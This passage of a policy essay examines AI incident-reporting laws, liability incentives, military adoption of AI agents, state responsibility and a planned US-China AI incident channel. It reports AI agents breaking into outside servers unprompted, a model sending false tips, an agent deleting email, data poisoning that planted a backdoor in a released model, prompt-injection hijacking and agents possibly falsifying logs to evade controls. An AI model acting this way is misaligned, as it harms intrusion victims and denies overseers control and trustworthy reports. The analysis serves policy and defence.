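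Michael said on 4 November that the government would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The Force does not seem to have published the list by early December. Without it, a company cannot easily tell which law, if any, it would break by keeping quiet about an incident.

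At a White House meeting on 12 November, the Force's officials instead urged agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that companies would be more willing to report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this account from an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg. The official said that agencies' standards for punishing companies after an incident might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information.

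In a memo dated 13 October and made public on 5 November, the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities, and write guidance on when to prosecute and how to judge a company's compliance measures. On request, prosecutors are to notify the task force when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review points out that this could slow investigations. It could also make enforcement more consistent, since offices might otherwise treat similar incidents differently.

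In November, a company deciding whether to report an incident therefore faced a threat from the Force, along with an informal promise of leniency from the same people. The Justice Department had not yet explained when it would prosecute. The promise is also limited, because agencies can hold back their own enforcement but generally cannot stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing. A cautious lawyer would want Congress to pass the protection into law, or at least want it in writing.

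### What the laws require

In the United States, the main laws that require developers to report incidents with advanced AI are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act covers developers of the most capable models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices.

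| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act | Developers of similar models | Much the same incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
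| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, a final report later |

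All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, or decides that it has had one. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip, then notified the police within days, in early October. A 24-hour deadline would have brought the warning forward only slightly. To speed up detection, a law would have to require companies to look for incidents.

Illinois has taken another approach with the first American law requiring AI developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The annual audits start in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. An auditor with enough access could find incidents that a company had missed or hidden, but perhaps many months late, so annual audits can't replace prompt reporting. Employees may speak up sooner, and the laws in California and Connecticut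 protect those who do.

California dropped an audit requirement before passing SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had included one in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener expected audits to return eventually. He also criticized a December 2025 executive order in which Trump discouraged states from regulating AI. There is no comparable federal law, so blocking the state laws would leave American officials with little more than voluntary reports.

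### One small break-in under each rule

Suppose an AI agent in training enters another company's server without being told to, reads one internal file and leaves. Nobody is hurt and the damage is slight.

Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report this. Developers must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least roughly $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. That might include an agent that falsified its logs, but not one that only broke in.

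The Hugging Face break-in was far more serious than this example, but California officials said it also fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Wiener calls the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The vetoed SB 1047 might have covered the break-in, because it would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

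The RAISE Act would probably give the same result as SB 53, since New York revised it to follow California's law closely. The RAISE Act's shorter deadline makes no difference if the event is not reportable.

The answer under the EU AI Act is less clear. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and reading one file is unlikely to count. The voluntary code that accompanies the act also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. The code would cover a small intrusion only if it counted as "serious", and perhaps only if the developer ever meant to sell the model in Europe. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, even though most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

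If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in a commercial product, the Cyber Resilience Act could require the product's maker, not the agent's developer, to report it. But the act counts a flaw as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. Lawmakers wrote this with human attackers in mind, and it is uncertain whether an agent that nobody instructed, or its developer, counts as a malicious actor. This should not matter to the maker, because someone else could use the same flaw the next day.

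The voluntary American practices cover the break-in most clearly. It is a control incident, so the developer should notify the other company, and the agencies invite the developer to tell them too. The Force's demand for immediate disclosure would presumably also cover the break-in. Neither the practices nor the demand is enforceable by itself.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a notable change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal addresses the delay in detection, which the reporting deadlines do not. But it would not cover the visa applications or the Philadelphia tip,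 because the models sent those through forms open to anyone.

On 18 November Newsom released broader recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had recently signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. New York's law, which is modelled on SB 53 and has the same gap, supports this view.

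GovAI recommends that reporting laws include near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such laws would need to define an incident. NIST's definition is a poor fit because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which a company may not know within 72 hours. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, as events that caused real-world harm or could have. A company could apply that definition on the first day and report the cause when it finds out.

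### Penalties or protection

A company that reports an incident gives regulators and victims a record of what failed and when its staff knew. Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are also the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Suppose a report would lead to lawsuits and fines costing R on average. If the company says nothing, there is a probability q that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it pays R plus a penalty F for staying silent. Reporting is then cheaper only if

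F > R × (1 − q) / q

If R is $20 million and q is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $180 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company that earns $20 billion a year, so its fines could be large enough if the authorities imposed them.

Protecting reports and making incidents harder to hide both reduce the penalty needed. If legal protection lowered R to $2 million, the penalty would have to exceed $18 million. If audits, whistleblowers and better logs instead raised q to 50%, with R still at $20 million, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. With both changes, it would have to exceed $2 million. Companies also care about their reputations and their relations with the government, which may be why Anthropic reported the visa applications though no law required it. But a reporting system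 should not depend on every developer making the same choice.

Aviation both requires incident reports and protects people who make them, partly because of an accident that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood when they could descend, and the plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

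American aircraft operators must now report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators immediately. Pilots and others can also report less serious events in confidence to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million of these confidential reports.

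NASA receives the reports because it has no power to punish pilots. AI developers have less reason to trust the Super Intelligence Force, because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has been preparing possible action against AI companies over product safety. Developers would probably be more candid with an agency that does not enforce the law, such as NIST, which already invites voluntary reports.

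Confidentiality protects AI companies less than it protects airlines and pilots. Thousands of airlines and pilots file reports, so NASA can hide who sent one. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and the details of an incident would often identify the developer. Limits on how others may use a report therefore matter more for AI. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure sets such limits. It directs CISA to require reports within 72 hours but bars courts from admitting them as evidence. Victims can still sue and prove what happened with other evidence.

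*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. That is a better model than limiting liability for the incident itself, as the Force's officials seem to have proposed. If a developer knew that reporting would cancel its liability, it would have less reason to prevent the break-in, and the victim would bear the losses. The paper also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. This would penalise developers that stay silent without anyone having to prove their silence in court.

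Most studies favour a mixture of mandatory and voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining both with reports from the public, drawing on systems in other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* draws lessons on mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels from nine case studies in safety-critical industries. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that warnings have to reach the people who can act on them. For agents, governments could reasonably require reports whenever an agent enters an outside party's systems, however small the damage, and protect voluntary reports of near-misses inside a laboratory.

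OpenAI's near-misses might have justified a stricter rule. If the message board that its responders found on 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by about 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the attack began. Another developer that read the report could have checked its own test environments for a similar message board, even if officials had understood the discovery no better than OpenAI did.

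## Can armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on AI agents?

The Pentagon has already decided to use AI agents widely. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's 2026 strategy calls for agents to support work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Mahmood (2026) quotes this with approval in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He worries that security problems will slow the plan down.

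### What changes when the user is a state

A hostile state can wait longer to use a working injection than a criminal, who will usually use it soon because it earns nothing until then and somebody may fix the flaw. The state could practise on its own copy of a model that an enemy army uses, keep a working attack secret for years, and use it on the first day of a war against every unit that runs the model. The model could have a clean record in peacetime exercises and still be vulnerable, because no exercise would have included the attack.

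States also have the resources to corrupt a model before anyone buys it. Mahmood suggests they could recruit a developer's employees or plant so much poisoned text that some of it reaches the training data. He describes a 2025 case in which a lone researcher put manipulated text into public code repositories. DeepSeek later collected the text in training data for its R1 model, and the researcher used the resulting backdoor to bypass the released model's restrictions.

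This goes further than the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, because the text got past a real developer's filters. But the text made the model break its rules only when the researcher prompted it. Mahmood is more worried about a model with "secret loyalties" that quietly works for a foreign government, but he cites only theory and no actual cases.

Failures in armed forces and intelligence agencies are also more likely to stay secret. Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, publicly described running to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her email. If an agent deleted files on a classified network, other agencies might never hear of it and could make the same mistake.

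The most serious difference between military and commercial use is how others may interpret an error. A company whose agent enters the wrong network may face a lawsuit, but if an army's agent does so, the other side may think an attack has begun.

### Is distrust the obstacle?

Mahmood argues that better security would speed the adoption of AI agents. NIST's CAISI has said that security concerns hinder their use in US agencies, and he thinks officials would deploy more of them if they had standards to rely on. He wants the Pentagon to buy only from developers that protect their training data and vet their staff, the NSA and CISA to stage mock attacks on developers that consent, and Congress to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on research into reliable AI. He also asks the government to state that developers may share information about threats, which they hesitate to do because they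 fear antitrust cases.

Most of this would be useful even if it didn't speed up adoption. The link to adoption is plausible but rests largely on what officials and companies say is holding them back. A standard would also give false confidence if it certified agents that attackers could still hijack, and Mahmood acknowledges that researchers have found ways to hijack every frontier model.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), which the three CNAS researchers sent to CAISI in March, explains why it is hard to gain confidence in an agent. Ordinary software follows instructions that its developers can read, but an agent chooses its own actions, so an organisation has to trust its judgement as well as its execution. Nobody can test an agent exhaustively or trace a failure to a line of code, and retraining may fix the cases that testers know about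 but leave similar ones unfixed.

An agent may also show no obvious sign that it has been compromised. Conventional malware usually leaves files or connections that an investigator can find, whereas the only sign of a hijacked agent may be slightly wrong work. An intelligence agent that left one report out of every summary would be very hard to catch. Hayum and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting agents that suddenly request unusual data or computing power, and they want CAISI to help develop a shared list of such warning signs. The list would help against theft but much less against a biased summary.

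They also suggest that companies keep records of agents' behaviour for a minimum period, for example 30 days. Thirty days would have been too short for the Medicare intrusion, and a state willing to wait could stay hidden for longer.

Four researchers at West Point's Army Cyber Institute describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do in cyber operations and what armed forces can safely control. In Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, the gap sustains itself:

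1. Agents are unreliable and easy to manipulate, so operators do not trust them.
2. Without trust, armed forces deploy few agents and gain little experience.
3. Without experience, officials write rules that are too strict or too loose, or write none.
4. Without good rules, the same abilities spread to adversaries.
5. Adversaries' use of agents puts pressure on armed forces to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the first problem.

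The technical problems differ between attack and defence. Dotterrer and colleagues report that attacking agents often stop after reaching one objective, or pursue a trivial flaw when a critical one is nearby. Some of this evidence is already outdated, since Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's 32-step attack. But the network in that test had no defenders, and a military operator may get only one try against a defended network.

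Developers usually train defensive agents by trial and error in simulated networks. The simulators tend to show the agent everything, but real defenders get incomplete information, and get it late. Many of these agents also accept only inputs of a fixed size, so an agent trained on one network needs retraining before it can protect a larger one. This is a serious drawback for an army whose networks change as its units move.

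The later steps of the loop are less certain. The four researchers developed the loop in weekly discussions over three months and did not measure how strongly one step causes the next. They say adversaries face no comparable constraints on adoption, but foreign commanders also have reasons not to use an agent that invents findings. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 still had people approve the break-ins.

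Armed forces could also gain experience without relying on agents in real operations, by running them in exercises or having them make recommendations that nobody follows automatically. Distrust of agents would then be less likely to lead to bad rules. The West Point team favours a similar approach for offensive operations, with people directing the operation and agents carrying out parts of it.

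The three groups agree on most remedies, including tighter access and more research, but differ on hesitation to adopt agents. Mahmood mostly regards it as a cost, while Hayum and colleagues warn that adoption could either stall or go ahead unchecked until a serious breach forces everyone to stop. Given the evidence about hijacking, hesitation seems right for any agent that reads an adversary's text and can also act on classified systems. It is harder to defend for an agent that sorts spare-parts orders on an isolated network.

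Intelligence analysts would benefit from an agent that reads both secret files and the open internet, but instructions on a hostile web page could then make it send the secrets out. Cutting the agent off from the internet closes that route, but planted text in a downloaded document could still distort its conclusions.

### Research, law and the policy on weapons

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs worked without human help to find and patch flaws in their own software and attack their rivals' software. The programs handled only the file formats and types of flaw that the contest specified, and their methods did not carry over to ordinary networks. Another DARPA programme, GARD, funded defences against adversarial examples and published tools for testing those defences.

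IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI in which research teams received trained models and had to identify those containing backdoors. Detection methods generally need access to a model's weights. An agency that uses a commercial model through the developer's service usually lacks this access and must rely on the developer's assurance that the model has no backdoor.

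Congress has dealt with part of this in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026. As Mahmood summarises it, section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt an AI security policy that covers prompt injection, tampering and supply chain attacks, and section 1513 calls for a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI the Pentagon uses. He objects that the act sets no timetable for the standards and that they would apply only to the Pentagon's suppliers. The limit to suppliers matters because a supplier's programmers may write military software using another company's model.

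The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The directive, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. An agent that selects its own targets on a network would therefore not need the review that the directive would normally require for a drone that selects its own targets.

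Cyber agents are still subject to the law of armed conflict and the usual approvals for operations. That law requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian targets and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, so it assumes that someone does the weighing. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research, led by one of them, suggesting that an agent can sometimes act in the spirit of these rules without a person approving each step. They add that agents may avoid errors that people make under stress. That is possible, but an agent fooled by planted text could make a worse error than a tired officer would, and make it on many networks at once.

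### Dependence on private suppliers

Armed forces buy the most capable AI models from a few companies, which also decide what the models will refuse to do. The usual safeguards block hacking requests, which is a problem for military cyber units whose job is hacking. Engineers can remove the refusals from models with published weights, but these models are less capable than the best ones. Dotterrer and colleagues therefore suggest that AI companies supply special versions to the military.

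A military unit using such a version would need stronger controls to isolate it and monitor it closely. OpenAI had switched off its hacking classifiers when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a military version would also run largely without them.

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that designation in court. By May, according to Mahmood, the Pentagon's suppliers no longer included every leading AI company.

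Each side had a reasonable argument. An elected government answers to voters for how it fights, and a commander can't let a vendor's terms of use restrict an operation already under way. But Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the evidence on hijacking supports this. Contract terms are a weak way to settle the question, because the Pentagon can turn to a supplier with looser ones. A law on autonomous weapons and surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

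The dispute also showed how quickly armed forces can lose a supplier, so they need a tested backup model as much as businesses do.

### What a company's home state owes

OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government system without instructions from the US government. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for its own organs and for private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for a company just because the company is based there. The United States would have been responsible for the intrusion if one of its agencies had directed the agent or had later adopted the intrusion as its own.

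The rule is much stricter for a military agent. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. If an army's agent broke into a foreign ministry unprompted, the state would very probably still be responsible, even if the army called it a control incident.

The home state of a private company may have a separate duty to prevent harm or give warning. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and did not warn the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states.

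Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and a UN group of experts recommended a version of it in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. If it does apply, a government that learned a company's agents were inside a foreign system would have to take reasonable steps to stop them, such as warning the victim.

Because the duty depends on knowledge, it gives governments a reason to avoid learning about intrusions. A government that requires companies to report incidents will learn of more intrusions and so take on more duties, while one that does not can more easily say that it did not know.

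### Telling an accident from an operation

The victim of an intrusion sees commands and stolen credentials, not the instructions behind them. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, but a government in a military crisis might have only hours to decide how to respond.

Behaviour offers some clues. An agent that wanders through irrelevant files and makes no effort to hide looks more like an accident than an operation. The odds of an operation after seeing such a clue are

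odds before × P(clue if operation) / P(clue if accident)

Suppose analysts start with a 30% probability that the intrusion was deliberate, and think careless behaviour is five times as likely in an accidental intrusion as in a deliberate one. If they observe careless behaviour, the probability falls to about 8%. But a state that knows how analysts reason can make its agents behave carelessly. If careless behaviour is then equally likely in both cases, the probability stays at 30%. Even 8% would be alarming if the agent were inside a system that controls nuclear weapons.

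The home state's claim that an intrusion was an accident is weak evidence, because a government that ordered the intrusion would say the same. The developer's records would be better evidence, particularly the task it gave the agent and the agent's full transcript. A developer could make these records more credible by filing a hash of its logs with a neutral body every day, though this would not show that the records were complete. Governments may also refuse to hand over transcripts that reveal what their best models can do.

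Timing may be the most persuasive evidence that an incident was an accident. Spies rarely announce an operation before the victim finds it, so an early warning suggests an accident, while the same explanation is much less persuasive after discovery. To give such a warning, a government needs a way to reach the other side and must learn of the incident before the victim does.

### The US-China channel

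On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A channel could help when an AI agent enters the wrong network. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

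The announcement left open what counts as an incident and who would answer a call. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds. The consultant Paul Triolo expected a notification when an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

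If an agent entered a Chinese health portal the way OpenAI's agent entered one in Australia, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would mean more calls and more embarrassment for companies. It would also give officials practice and cover small intrusions that a nervous government might mistake for reconnaissance. Triolo adds that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, which no general US federal law yet does.

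Two months of diplomacy have produced little that outsiders can check. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed establishing the channel among the aims of the talks, so it was apparently not yet working. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Neither government seems to have said since then that the channel is open or that anyone has used it.

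Bessent did announce an understanding on military AI the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would stop a defensive agent from blocking an intruder on a military network by itself, while the second could allow an agent to break into foreign networks unsupervised, as long as nobody considered the break-in a major operation.

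No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the official Chinese news agency quoted Xi as saying AI should remain under human control, but the quotation does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Checking would be difficult, because a network intrusion looks much the same to its victim whether or not an officer approved it.
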